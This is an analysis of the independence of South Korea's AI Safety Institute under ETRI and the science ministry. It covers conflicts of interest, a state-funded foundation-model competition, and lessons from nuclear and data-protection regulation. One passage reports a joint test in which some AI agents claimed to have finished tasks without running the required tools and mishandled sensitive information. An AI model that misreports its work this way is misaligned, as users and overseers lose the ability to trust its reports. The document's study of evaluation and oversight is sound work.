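The webzine appears to describe the government's programme for home-grown foundation models. Korea AISI carried out the safety evaluation for that programme. If so, the institute has already tested entries in a programme its host was taking part in.

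AI is becoming more important to ETRI. In November 2026 it was redefining its official roles, and the first of the six is to develop core AI technology that everyone can trust and use (Kim Young-jun, 2026, *AI, 차세대 통신 중심 R&R 재정립...전략연구사업 수행 근간 마련*). In July it named a head for its physical AI laboratory (physical AI covers robots and other machines). Park Hee-bum's notice *한국전자통신연구원(ETRI)* (2026) lists that laboratory among the units that report directly to ETRI's management, so it ranks roughly equal to the safety institute.

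Suppose ETRI finishes a new model and plans to license it to hospitals. The institute's testers find that a user can prompt the model to give instructions for making a toxin. They tell Kim, whose unit is part of ETRI. ETRI's president has promised the government results in AI, and its commercialisation staff have customers waiting. Some of the testers may be on loan from ETRI's laboratories and expect to return.

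Management could suppress the result without ordering the testers to hide it, by asking for another round of tests, questioning the method, or suggesting a private fix before anyone writes a report. Each request would be reasonable in a real scientific dispute, so it would be difficult to tell interference from ordinary caution.

The AI Basic Act has an article on when members of the presidential AI committee must or may step aside from a matter because of a conflict of interest. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the Act's articles has no equivalent for the safety institute. ETRI and the safety institute could adopt such a rule themselves, for example by agreeing that another organisation will always test ETRI's models. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body, has already worked with the safety institute on an evaluation, and Singapore's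 AI safety institute has run joint tests with the Korean institute.

The problem is milder when the institute tests products from ETRI's partners. If a company licenses ETRI's technology or develops a product with ETRI, a bad result would embarrass both. The testers may not know about the relationship, since ETRI is large and has many partners. Publishing a list of those partners with each evaluation would be enough to let readers judge for themselves.

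ETRI's competitors have a different reason to worry, because giving Korea AISI an unreleased model means giving it to a unit of an organisation that trains its own. They have to trust the institute to protect the model, and they can refuse access before release. ETRI's role as a developer could therefore keep the institute from running some of its most useful tests, even if nobody at ETRI ever looks at a competitor's secrets.

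### How the institute describes its work

At the institute's launch in November 2024, its director, Kim Myung-joo, spoke mainly to industry. Asia Business Daily's headline quoted Kim as saying "We Are Not a Regulatory Agency" and promising to prevent obstacles to Korean AI companies' expansion abroad. Kim also said that the institute and its consortium of companies and universities would share solutions to keep safety regulations from becoming obstacles. In Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, Kim described the institute as a collaborative body that would help domestic AI companies reduce the risks that hold back their global competitiveness.

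The statement about regulation was accurate, and it made sense for a new institute that needed companies to give it access. The promise about competitiveness is harder to reconcile with the Act's protective purpose. Finding a dangerous fault can serve both aims if the fault would hurt a company's exports. But some faults harm people without reducing the company's sales, and an institute that measured its success by competitiveness would have little reason to look for them.

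Two years later, in the November 2026 interview, Kim talked much more about the public, warning that AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, could harm people who had never used them. The institute plans to open a website, in early 2027 at the soonest, where people can report harm and get information or a referral to the right agency. It will also check the reports from the 80 volunteers, use them in its evaluations and share them with the companies concerned. These channels could make the institute less reliant on the ministry and developers for ideas on what to test.

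Kim has also suggested that South Korea could test American and Chinese models if neither country would let the other inspect its models. He called this a hope, and said South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and better evaluation (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*).

That ambition gives the ministry its own reason to want an independent institute. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept a Korean report on the other's models if it suspected that Korean trade interests had shaped the conclusions. A tester that belongs to a developer will find it harder to persuade both governments that it is neutral, even if Kim is right that people who have built frontier models are better at testing them.

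Kim's own requests have been about access to models and the secure testing facility, and he has left Lee Jeong-heon to argue for separate control over the budget and staff. This doesn't necessarily mean Kim is content with the arrangement, since it is awkward for a director inside ETRI to campaign against ETRI's control.

### Who chooses the tests and who can block a report

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute tested 42 models from South Korea and abroad. Some were open models, which anybody can download, so their developers can't prevent the institute from testing them. If a company offers a closed model online, the institute can try it as any customer could, but it learns less that way.

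The institute's director can choose freely among released models to test, but developers can veto tests before release and any test that requires a look inside a closed model. This veto matters most for new and powerful systems, because a warning is more useful before the product reaches the public. The state also sends work to the institute, which has tested AI for the National Assembly before the Assembly put it to use.

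Testing 42 models in sixteen months works out to more than two and a half a month, so a technical team of about six must have kept many of the tests short or automated them. Such tests are a sensible way to compare models on standard questions, but they are unlikely to find a danger that takes an expert several weeks to uncover. Being able to choose between many quick tests and a few thorough ones is an important part of an evaluator's independence, and a small staff limits that choice.

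The institute published its list of the 42 models in May 2026. According to Lee Na-yeon, the list gave the models' names and the subjects of the tests but no data. A far more detailed joint report with Singapore's institute followed on 15 June. It found that AI agents could mishandle sensitive information while following ordinary instructions, and that some claimed to have completed a task without running the necessary tools. The report identified the models only as A, B and C, so readers could not tell whose products had these faults.

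By June 2026 the safety ratings and detailed scores of most models were still private. The main exception was Kanana, a model from Kakao, the company behind South Korea's dominant messaging app. The institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association presented their test of Kanana as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

Under the more open policy that Kim announced that month, the institute will publish as much as it can about future evaluations unless the company refuses, and it may leave out a model's name if the company asks. But companies have more reason to refuse when their results are bad, so the published results may make Korean AI look safer than it is.

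For downloadable models this veto is a policy choice, because the institute can test them without the developer's help. It could give the company a few weeks to correct errors and then publish the results. The veto is easier to defend for unreleased models, since a developer that expects bad publicity may not let the testers in at all. Even then, the institute could publish the number of refusals to show how much was missing.

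Under the policy, if the AI Safety Institute tested an ETRI model, ETRI would have the right as its developer to refuse publication, even though ETRI also hosts the institute.

People in the industry told Lee Na-yeon that they thought there was another reason for the earlier secrecy: the institute was uncomfortable about exposing a gap between foreign and domestic models, particularly the domestic models in the ministry's own development programme. If they are right, this is the clearest known case of promotion influencing the institute's work, but it is an inference by unnamed outsiders. A new institute might also have kept results private because it did not yet trust its methods, had promised confidentiality, or feared that details of a successful attack could help criminals.

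The institute has not published a damaging result about a named Korean company against that company's wishes, and under its present policy it would not. One such report would be better evidence of practical independence than any number of reports that leave the company unnamed.

### The case for ETRI as host

Placing the institute in ETRI was quick. Lee Jong-ho, then the science minister, announced the plan in May 2024 (Daum, *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, 2024), and the institute opened six months later. An independent public corporation would have needed its own law, offices, accounts and staff before it could test anything, while ETRI could lend its people and administration immediately.

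ETRI also had relevant expertise. It spent more than five years on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard for testing AI systems that ETRI says it was the first to establish. Researchers who know how developers train large models can often guess where the models are weak. In 2024 the government had also just relaxed its rules for public research institutes, which Bang expected to make it easier to recruit well-known people. Recruiting them through the civil service might have been harder.

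South Korea has already benefited from the speed and will not lose that benefit by changing the arrangement now. The advantage in equipment looks doubtful because the testers have so few servers. Expertise is the best remaining reason to stay in ETRI, but the institute could keep much of it through secondments and joint projects without leaving ETRI in charge of recruitment.

When the institute opened, Asia Business Daily reported that its affiliation with ETRI had limited it and that it was short of staff. Nearly two years later it had six technical evaluators. Money and a worldwide shortage of specialists explain part of the small staff, so it can't all be attributed to ETRI.

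Hosting the institute at ETRI was a sensible way to start, but it has become difficult to justify as a permanent arrangement, mainly because of ETRI's own plans. In 2024 ETRI was a telecommunications and computing laboratory with some AI projects, but in 2026 its president wants AI at the centre and AI development comes first in its list of official roles. The more ETRI's success depends on AI, the more awkward it becomes to employ people who look for faults in AI.

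### The six questions for Korea AISI

1. **Who appoints and can dismiss the head?** ETRI led the search for Kim Myung-joo and the ministry announced the result. If Kim publishes awkward results before his term ends in November 2027, the choice between keeping and replacing him will be an early test of how much criticism ETRI and the ministry accept.

2. **Who controls the money and staff?** The money comes from the state budget, and ETRI handles recruitment. The director can ask for more of both but cannot secure either alone. This is the weakest point in the institute's position, because a shortage of testers limits everything else it does.

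3. **Who chooses the work?** The institute has most freedom with models that are already public. Developers decide whether it can test unreleased ones, and government programmes take up some of its time.

4. **Who decides what it publishes?** Kim announced the publication policy, which suggests that the director has a good deal of control in practice. But companies can refuse publication.

5. **What legal powers does it have?** It cannot force a company to hand over a model or documents. The power to investigate under Article 40 belongs to the ministry. If a developer shut the testers out, the institute would have to persuade the ministry to step in, and the ministry might be funding that developer.

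6. **Who can overrule it?** The government and companies may ignore its findings, as they may with any adviser. ETRI and the ministry can also influence which findings exist in the first place, through the budget, hiring and access to models.

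## The science ministry's higher rank and its state-funded AI models

In October 2025 the science minister, who both promotes AI and enforces the AI Basic Act, became one of South Korea's two deputy prime ministers. The ministry was already running a publicly funded competition to build a Korean AI model. The competition is a useful test case because the ministry set the rules, paid for the contestants' computing and decided which contestants stayed in.

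### The new deputy prime minister

The government announced the change on 7 September 2025, presenting the minister as a "control tower" for science, technology and AI policy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister for Science and Technology Reinstated After 17 Years* (2025). The Cabinet approved the amended Government Organization Act on 30 September.

Under the Act, a deputy prime minister oversees and coordinates the central agencies in a policy field, on the prime minister's orders. The other deputy covers the economy. MLex's *South Korea's science ministry upgraded to lead government AI policy* (2025) described the new power as authority to direct other government bodies on AI. That is probably too strong, because a coordinator can call meetings, ask for reports and propose compromises, but needs the prime minister's backing to make another minister comply.

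The ministry also gained an AI Policy Office. The office is meant to help make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister System for Science, Technology, and Artificial Intelligence Officially Launched*. It includes the division that works on the AI Basic Act's safety rules. On the day of the Cabinet vote, the ministry launched six AI task forces with about 40 outside experts. Shin & Kim's *과기정통부, 「AI 핵심 프로젝트 TF」 발대식 개최* (2025) lists their subjects as public-facing services, scientific research, government use, the business ecosystem, training, and infrastructure; none of the six is about safety.

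Ministers resumed regular meetings on science and technology on 24 November 2025 after a four-year gap. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok chaired that day's meeting, and the government plans to hold one every month, according to Asia Business Daily's *First Science and Technology Ministerial Meeting under Lee Administration*.

South Korea had a similar post from 2004 to 2008. The science minister chaired the ministers' meeting in place of the economy minister and promoted new industries such as biotechnology, cars and robotics. A new president, Lee Myung-bak, then abolished the post and merged the ministry with the education ministry, according to Asia Business Daily. The present minister's field is wider in practice because hospitals, banks, schools and the army all use AI, and the minister now has an AI law to enforce. A new government could quickly remove the rank again, so any safety arrangement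 that relies on it may not outlast the current president.

### Budgets, rules and disputes

Suppose the drug safety ministry wants stricter tests for AI software that reads X-rays.

It first needs money to develop the tests. The science ministry reviews other ministries' main research programmes before the government settles its budget, as it did before the reorganisation. Its higher rank gives its opinion more weight, but the budget authorities and the National Assembly can still disagree.

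Next, the drug safety ministry drafts a rule and consults other ministries. The science ministry could always object at this stage, but its minister can now also raise the rule with other ministers as an obstacle to AI use. In April 2026 the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a review of each ministry's progress in adopting AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology*, which misspells his name. A ministry that has to report its AI adoption has less reason to propose a rule that slows adoption.

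If the two ministries cannot agree, the dispute goes to the prime minister. As a deputy prime minister, Bae outranks the head of the drug safety ministry. Bae could not cancel the rule or sign it on the other ministry's behalf, but the drug safety ministry might drop it before the dispute reached the prime minister.

Most of the minister's influence is informal. The law gives the minister a right to coordinate, and the rest comes from rank, regular access to the prime minister and other ministries' wish to avoid disputes they expect to lose. Informal influence is harder for the public to check than a written order. There is no public record of a regulator abandoning a safety rule because of Bae's new rank.

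The PIPC is better protected because the data protection law exempts its investigations and penalties from the prime minister's general power to supervise agencies. As a deputy who acts on the prime minister's orders, Bae can hardly have more power over these cases than the prime minister has, so he almost certainly cannot tell the PIPC to drop an investigation or reduce a fine. But the exemption does not cover all of the PIPC's work on policy and legislation, so the science minister could press for changes if the PIPC proposed tighter limits on using personal data to train AI.

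The reorganisation can be read as strengthening the ministry that promotes AI without raising the rank of the regulators. Drug safety, data protection and finance officials now deal with a more senior science minister, whose success depends partly on how fast those officials adopt AI.

The science minister's higher rank can also be seen as giving safety a senior advocate. Several ministries regulate AI within their own fields, and a deputy prime minister can get them to share incident reports, close gaps and remove duplicate rules. A minister of this rank can also secure money for Korea AISI more easily than the head of a laboratory can. The ministry has shown it can be strict with technology companies. Its 2026 work plan included punitive fines over hacking at telecoms and platform companies, alongside the goal of a Korean AI model among the world's top ten, according to Asia Business Daily's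 *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*.

The first reading fits the early record better, since the task forces, the AI Policy Office and the review of adoption all serve to promote AI. The second describes what the post makes possible, and Bae could make it partly true by asking every ministry to report on AI accidents as well as AI adoption.

### The competition for a Korean foundation model

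In June 2025, the ministry launched a project to develop "sovereign" AI foundation models, which South Korea can build and control without relying on foreign companies. The winners were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam Hyun-woo's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026).

Five teams of companies and research organisations began work in August 2025, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. ETRI, which hosts Korea AISI, belonged to the NC AI team and was the only government-funded research institute in the competition.

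The government supported the teams mainly with computing power, data and help with recruiting. For the third stage, the ministry is lending each of the three remaining teams graphics processors that would cost about 40 billion won to rent for six months, or 120 billion won in total (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). Renting one team's processors for those six months would cost more than four times Korea AISI's entire 2026 budget.

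| Team leader | First round, January 2026 | Second round, August 2026 | Benchmark index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Advanced in first place | Advanced | 31 |
| SK Telecom | Advanced | Advanced | 35 |
| Upstage | Advanced | Advanced | 37 |
| Motif Technologies | Joined after this round | Out | 47 |
| Naver Cloud | Out, on originality | – | – |
| NC AI (with ETRI) | Out, on its scores | – | – |

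The index in the last column comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and office work.

### What counts as built from scratch

The ministry had planned to drop one team in the first round, but on 15 January 2026 it dropped two. Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round* reports that NC AI fell short in the benchmark, expert and user evaluations. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud because its model did not meet the project's originality standard.

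The dispute was about an encoder, which turns images or sounds into numbers that a language model can process. Naver had used an encoder with weights (learned parameters) from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver had trained the language model itself and regarded the encoder as a standard part. The ministry decided that reusing weights broke the requirement to build the model independently. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible for AI, defended the decision at a briefing, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

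Both positions are reasonable. Developers commonly reuse published components, and rebuilding each one would be wasteful. But a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology has to limit what it reuses, and learned weights are a natural place to set that limit, because a team that can train its own weights can also repair and improve them without help.

The ministry's procedure is easier to criticise, because the ministry designed the competition, applied the standard and received the objections. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that teams had ten days to object, and that the ministry would recruit an extra team and let the losing teams apply again. Motif, a start-up, took the extra place. For the second round, the ministry raised the marks for originality and usefulness from 10 to 15.

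The ministry applied a vague technical term strictly when it ruled against Naver, one of the country's strongest AI developers. This counts against the idea that it is unwilling to disappoint the industry. But the decision was about conditions for the ministry's own funding, which it is entitled to set, and not about safety. The strict reading also served the project's goal of technological independence. Enforcing a safety rule against a favoured model would work against the project's goals, so the Naver decision is only weak evidence of how the ministry would handle such a case.

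### The second round and Motif's objection

In August 2026 the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for a review by ten outside experts and 25 for the opinions of users. LG advanced with the lowest score on the Artificial Analysis index, while Motif lost its place despite having by far the best.

The experts and a panel of ordinary citizens scored LG's team highest, while SK Telecom came first with professional users and in a benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Some margins were tiny; LG's score of 29.5 from the experts was less than a point above the four-team average.

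Money Today (2026) called the user evaluation the deciding factor. Ryu told reporters that no single category had decided the result and that Motif had done less well on usability. Motif objected and asked the ministry for detailed scores and criteria, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). The ministry published more detail on 20 August, but gave only the winner's score and the average in each category, saying that fuller disclosure could harm the companies. Motif did not regain its place, as only three teams remained in October.

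Motif's high index score does not prove that the result was unfair, because companies and public offices need a usable model, and benchmarks are a poor measure of usability. But the ministry could have published all the scores. Without them, outsiders cannot work out how close Motif came or which judges decided the result.

### Safety in the competition

Safety counted in the second round, but for very little. It was one of seven areas in NIA's benchmark, along with mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and instruction following. The benchmark was worth 15 points out of 100, so safety was worth about two if NIA weighted the areas equally.

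The four teams averaged 13.05 on this benchmark and the best scored 13.4, so no team can have finished more than 1.4 points behind the leader across all seven areas combined. In the user evaluation, by contrast, five points separated first place from fourth.

The experts also checked whether each model met a minimum standard of originality. Seo's account of the criteria includes no minimum standard for safety. A team could lose its place for using someone else's weights, as Naver had, while a team with a dangerous model would apparently have lost about two points. This reflects the purpose of the project, but a competition for models meant for industry and public services should have had a pass mark for safety too.

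NIA is an awkward choice to evaluate the models. ETRI says that NIA supplied data for its team's model, so the agency supported at least one competing team in a project whose later entries it scored. This did not necessarily distort the results, and ETRI's team had already been eliminated by the second round.

Korea AISI also evaluated models from the project, but neither it nor the ministry has published the method or the scores. The August scoring included no separate mark from the institute. The expert judges may have seen its findings, although nothing published shows that they did. The findings also came too late to stop a release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the institute had never tested a model before release, and that South Korea has no legal procedure for such tests. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether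 the government would introduce one.

The ministry replied that few governments publish evaluations of commercial models, and that South Korea had published one, of Kakao's Kanana. Kakao was not one of the project's teams, but the ministry presented the test as a comparison with foreign models. In December 2025 it announced that Kanana had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The foreign models were of similar size, which makes the comparison fairer, but both dated from mid-2024.

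The ministry's announcement served as an advertisement for a Korean product, although a ministry can truthfully report a good result, and Kakao deserves credit if its model is safer. The first published safety test would have done more for the institute's reputation if it had also explained clearly where Kanana failed. If the institute released its results for the three remaining teams before the final selection, readers could compare models that all have state support, including the ones that did badly.

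### The minister's former employer

President Lee Jae Myung chose Bae, then head of LG AI Research, as science minister in June 2025. That month Lee also made Ha Jung-woo, the head of Naver's AI centre, the first presidential secretary for AI, as Ahn Sung-mi (2025) reported in *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*. Both men's former employers then entered the competition.

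In 2025, Bae also chaired an AI policy committee at the Korea AI Software Industry Association, the industry's main association, according to his CV (BMBWF, *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea*, 2026). BMBWF, Austria's science ministry, copied the CV from the Korean ministry's website. The association also runs the support desk for companies with questions about the AI Basic Act.

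Early criticism of Bae's appointment was mostly about other issues. Scientists worried that a government full of AI specialists would neglect research outside AI, and some doubted that a newcomer from business would understand public institutions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *New science minister faces urgent tasks in AI, research and talent retention* (2025).

The AI Basic Act's recusal rule covers members of the presidential AI committee and does not mention the model project. Under South Korea's broader conflict-of-interest law, an organisation that employed an official in the two years before their appointment counts as an interested party. The official must report the connection and ask to be recused from certain kinds of decision, including the award of subsidies. LG AI Research appears to be such an organisation, and free use of the state's chips looks much like a subsidy.

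It is unclear whether Bae reported the connection or stepped aside from decisions about LG's team. Ryu announced the results of both rounds, which would fit with Bae recusing himself, but AI is part of Ryu's normal job. Bae has stayed involved in the project as a whole, speaking at its first public presentation in December 2025 and repeatedly defending it since.

There is no evidence that Bae helped LG. Outside experts and users gave LG's team its best marks in August, and the team placed first in January partly because it had the highest benchmark score. Officials checked the citizens on the panel for conflicts of interest, and Ryu said the panel's votes did not change the outcome. Naver's early exit also suggests that having a former executive in high office did not guarantee that a company would stay in the competition.

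The ministry could still have avoided the question by publishing a short statement on who made the decisions about LG and whether Bae saw the scores beforehand. It had good reason to, because it required such checks of citizens whose combined votes were worth ten points.

### From funder to shareholder

The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, but the project has already lost some of its importance. Bae said in August that the project's evaluation system lagged behind global standards, and in September the ministry was reportedly reconsidering whether to hold the last round. It decided to continue and to add a second project for frontier AI, meaning models near the limit of what is currently possible. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that Bae told the National Assembly the original project would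 spread AI through industry and the public sector, while frontier AI was needed to counter cyberattacks and work on unsolved problems.

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that the country needed both, because companies and public bodies would choose the stronger model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to first say what the new model was for and how long it would take.

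The frontier project will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, about 500 times Korea AISI's annual budget. The government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest on training data. It will provide the money as an equity investment that companies must match, according to Nam Hyun-woo's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026).

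Becoming a shareholder would make the conflict between the ministry's duties more serious, because the state would lose money if a safety problem delayed the product or reduced its sales. In the existing competition, the state lends out chips and can drop a team at the end of a round.

The new model may also be the first Korean one to be subject to the AI Basic Act's safety duties, which begin at 10²⁶ training operations. By a rough calculation, 10,000 of these processors could reach that threshold in two or three months. The science ministry would then have to decide whether a model it had commissioned and the state partly owned met the safety rules. If it had doubts, it would probably turn to Korea AISI, whose host has already competed to build such a model.

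## How South Korea separated safety from promotion in nuclear power and data protection

South Korea's science ministry once both promoted nuclear technology and policed its safety, much as it now does with AI. The state separated the two roles by moving the safety experts out of a research laboratory in 1990 and taking enforcement away from the ministry in 2011. In 2020 it created an independent data protection authority, partly to satisfy the European Union.

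### How nuclear safety left the laboratory and the ministry

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has developed nuclear technology since 1959 and transferred much of it to Korean industry. It also housed a nuclear safety centre, which became a separate body, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS). Wikipedia's article *Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute* lists KINS among KAERI's spin-offs, and a history from the current nuclear regulator, NSSC, dates KINS's founding to 1990.

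Until then the safety centre was in a similar position to Korea AISI at ETRI, since its staff judged a technology that their own employer was developing. The National Assembly gave KINS its own statute and made it a government corporation, with the legal personality that Korea AISI lacks. Under NSSC's *Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety Act*, KINS does research for safety regulation, measures environmental radiation and carries out technical work assigned by the regulator.

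KINS answered to the science ministry for another 21 years. The ministry had the legal authority, but KINS had the essential expertise, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to the Republic of Korea* (2011). The first step separated the evaluators from the developers but did not change the ministry's dual mandate. Moving Korea AISI out of ETRI but keeping it under the ministry would have the same effect.

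By 2011 the ministry was responsible for a five-yearly plan to promote nuclear energy and also licensed and inspected nuclear facilities. This conflict of interest was milder than the one in AI, because a different ministry ran the nuclear power programme. According to slides on the website of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, this is why there was no dispute over the regulation of power plants.

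Lawmakers introduced three bills for a separate regulator between July 2009 and March 2010. The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 sped up their work, and the Assembly passed a bill on 29 June. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC) began operating on 26 October, according to *Renovated Korean nuclear safety and security system*, a paper from Kyung Hee University. The commission took over KINS and a sister institute that works on non-proliferation. The science ministry kept nuclear policy and research, according to an IAEA country profile (2012).

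In April 2012 the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International described the commission's legal protections:

- The prime minister cannot use the general power to overrule ministries against the commission.
- The nine commissioners serve fixed three-year terms, renewable once, and the government can remove them against their will only in limited cases.
- Nobody may interfere in their work or give them unfair instructions.
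- Candidates must have been out of the nuclear industry for more than three years, and commissioners may not take part in politics.
- A member of the supporting technical committee who takes money from nuclear businesses can go to prison for up to ten years.

The director of Korea AISI also has a three-year term, but the AI Basic Act offers the post none of these protections.

### The treaty rule and the international reviews

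The Convention on Nuclear Safety has bound South Korea since 1996. Article 8 requires each member country to have a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy (text reproduced by the Red Cross federation, IFRC 2020).

The article does not require an independent commission, so countries have some choice in how they comply. But two offices are hardly separate if one minister can sacrifice safety for output. The treaty relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and imposes no penalties. South Korea kept its old arrangement for fifteen years after the treaty took effect.

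In July 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent sixteen senior experts from fourteen countries to review South Korea's system. They found no evidence that the ministry's two roles had weakened the country's focus on nuclear safety, but concluded that the arrangement broke the IAEA's safety standards, which require a regulator to be free from influences that might compromise safety. The standards require this separation as a precaution, without proof that a dual mandate has already done harm.

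The IAEA's experts were mostly regulators themselves, came at the Korean government's invitation and had two weeks, so they might have missed subtle interference. The IAEA itself has a mandate both to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to set safety standards. The Assembly had passed the reform bill two weeks before the team arrived, so the team's criticism did not cause the reform.

The team gave more useful advice about the new commission. It wanted the permanent commissioners to know about nuclear safety so that they could form their own opinions, and it warned against choosing members for their political or ideological affiliation.

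The IAEA (2014) called the commission independent and competent and found that South Korea had dealt with almost all the issues from 2011. Another team in 2024 also praised the regulator's independence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA, "South Korea's Nuclear Safety Level is High"*. But separation creates more boundaries between agencies, and South Korea had not finished defining them after thirteen years. The 2024 team wanted the government to consolidate safety policies from several documents and set out each agency's responsibilities clearly in law, The Korea Times reported.

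### Problems that remained in nuclear safety

In November 2012 the government disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts over about ten years. In May 2013, after a tip, the commission found that a testing company had faked results for safety-related control cables. It ordered two reactors to shut down and kept two others from running.

Much of the forgery predated the commission, so it reflects at least as badly on the old system. But a separate regulator did not prevent fraud in the supply chain, where manufacturers depended on test results from companies they paid. An AI safety system that relied on private testing firms would have the same weakness. The shutdowns are better evidence of what the commission could do, because they hurt a state-owned operator just before a summer of tight electricity supplies.

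The IAEA's reviewers later credited South Korea with learning from the forgeries, according to NucNet's *South Korea Has Taken Steps To Improve Public Information, Says IAEA* (2014). They also asked for enough resources for regulation and better coordination across government.

Appointments have caused longer-lasting trouble. Under the original rules, the president appointed the chair and vice chair at the prime minister's request and the other members at the chair's request, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Act on the Establishment and Operation of the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission*. One president could therefore shape the whole commission. The National Assembly later gained the right to recommend four of the nine members, which reduced the president's control but directly involved political parties in choosing the safety regulator's members.

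In February 2017 a Seoul court cancelled the commission's decision to let the ageing Wolsong 1 reactor keep running. One of its reasons was that two commissioners had recent ties to the nuclear industry that should have disqualified them. Local residents could enforce this eligibility rule against the commission because it was in a statute.

The next dispute concerned Kang Jung-min, a critic of the industry who had worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. A president who wanted to phase out nuclear power appointed him chair in 2018. Kang resigned that October after lawmakers questioned whether earlier research connected with KAERI had made him ineligible. The commission was separate from the ministry that promotes nuclear energy, but this did not protect it from governments' changing views of nuclear energy.

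The separation of nuclear safety from promotion was not guaranteed to last. In early 2013, less than two years after the split, an incoming government proposed moving the nuclear safety commission into a new science ministry. The government dropped the idea after opposition, but the commission lost its place under the president and now reports to the prime minister.

The commission also left one recommendation from the IAEA's 2014 follow-up review without an implementation plan. The recommendation was that nuclear operators should not be able to pay a fine instead of suspending operations when they break safety standards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Nuclear Safety Regulations to Be Reviewed by the International Atomic Energy Agency*. A fine lets a plant keep producing electricity, so the rules can still favour production even after safety regulation is separated from the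 ministry that promotes nuclear power.

### How the data protection authority became independent

Before August 2020, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) was mainly a deliberative committee, and the interior ministry and the communications regulator did most of the enforcement. South Korea then merged their data protection functions into the PIPC and gave it the rank of a ministry.

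Much of the pressure for an independent data protection supervisor came from the EU. The EU can issue an adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data about as well as EU law does. Companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. South Korea had prepared for one since 2015, but two rounds of talks failed before the Assembly amended the data protection law in January 2020, according to BIIA's *A New Framework for Transfers of Personal Data*. The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Officially Launched as Ministerial-Level Agency on the 5th* reported that an independent, unified supervisor was one of the EU's biggest requirements.

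The PIPC's first chair after the reform, Yoon Jong-in, said the new authority's independence had unblocked the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *1st Anniversary Press Conference of the Personal Information Protection Commission*. Yoon had an interest in saying so, but the European side gave a similar account. A European Commission text on the Dutch site 1848.nl called the reform a major step in the talks, citing the PIPC's stronger powers to investigate and enforce. The EU's data protection board agreed that South Korea had an independent and effective supervisory system, according to EFDPO's *EDPB adopts opinion on draft South Korea Adequacy Decision*.

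The European Commission (2022) excluded from its decision credit information held by companies under the Financial Services Commission, which both makes financial policy and supervises the industry. The exclusion is consistent with the EU wanting independent supervisors, but it does not prove that the dual mandate was the reason.

South Korea accepted an independent data protection regulator partly to help its own companies, which could then handle European data more cheaply. Independence helped promotion in this case because the European Union made it a condition of its approval. No comparable foreign approval yet depends on who enforces the AI Basic Act.

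### The PIPC's AI cases

The PIPC has used its powers on AI since 2021. Its first major case concerned Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The start-up Scatter Lab had trained it on billions of messages from about 600,000 users of its other apps without properly telling them. The PIPC fined the company 103.3 million won, more than three times the current maximum fine under the AI Basic Act.

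In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the PIPC's recommendation. In April the PIPC found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, abroad without their consent. It recommended corrections but did not impose a fine, and downloads resumed within days.

In July 2026 the PIPC took up a case about recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and sought corrective measures from Apple subsidiaries. It also fined TikTok 10.3 billion won for collecting data about users' behaviour on other companies' services to target advertisements, according to The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026).

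The PIPC's largest penalties have followed data leaks. It fined the telecoms company KT 53.9 billion won in July 2026, as Prokerala's *HD Construction Equipment fined for employee data leak* (2026) reported. That is almost 1,800 times the AI Basic Act's maximum fine. In August 2025 it fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won, the same month SK Telecom's team began work in the government's AI model competition. The SK Telecom case did not concern AI, but it showed that the PIPC would heavily fine a company whose AI work the state was supporting.

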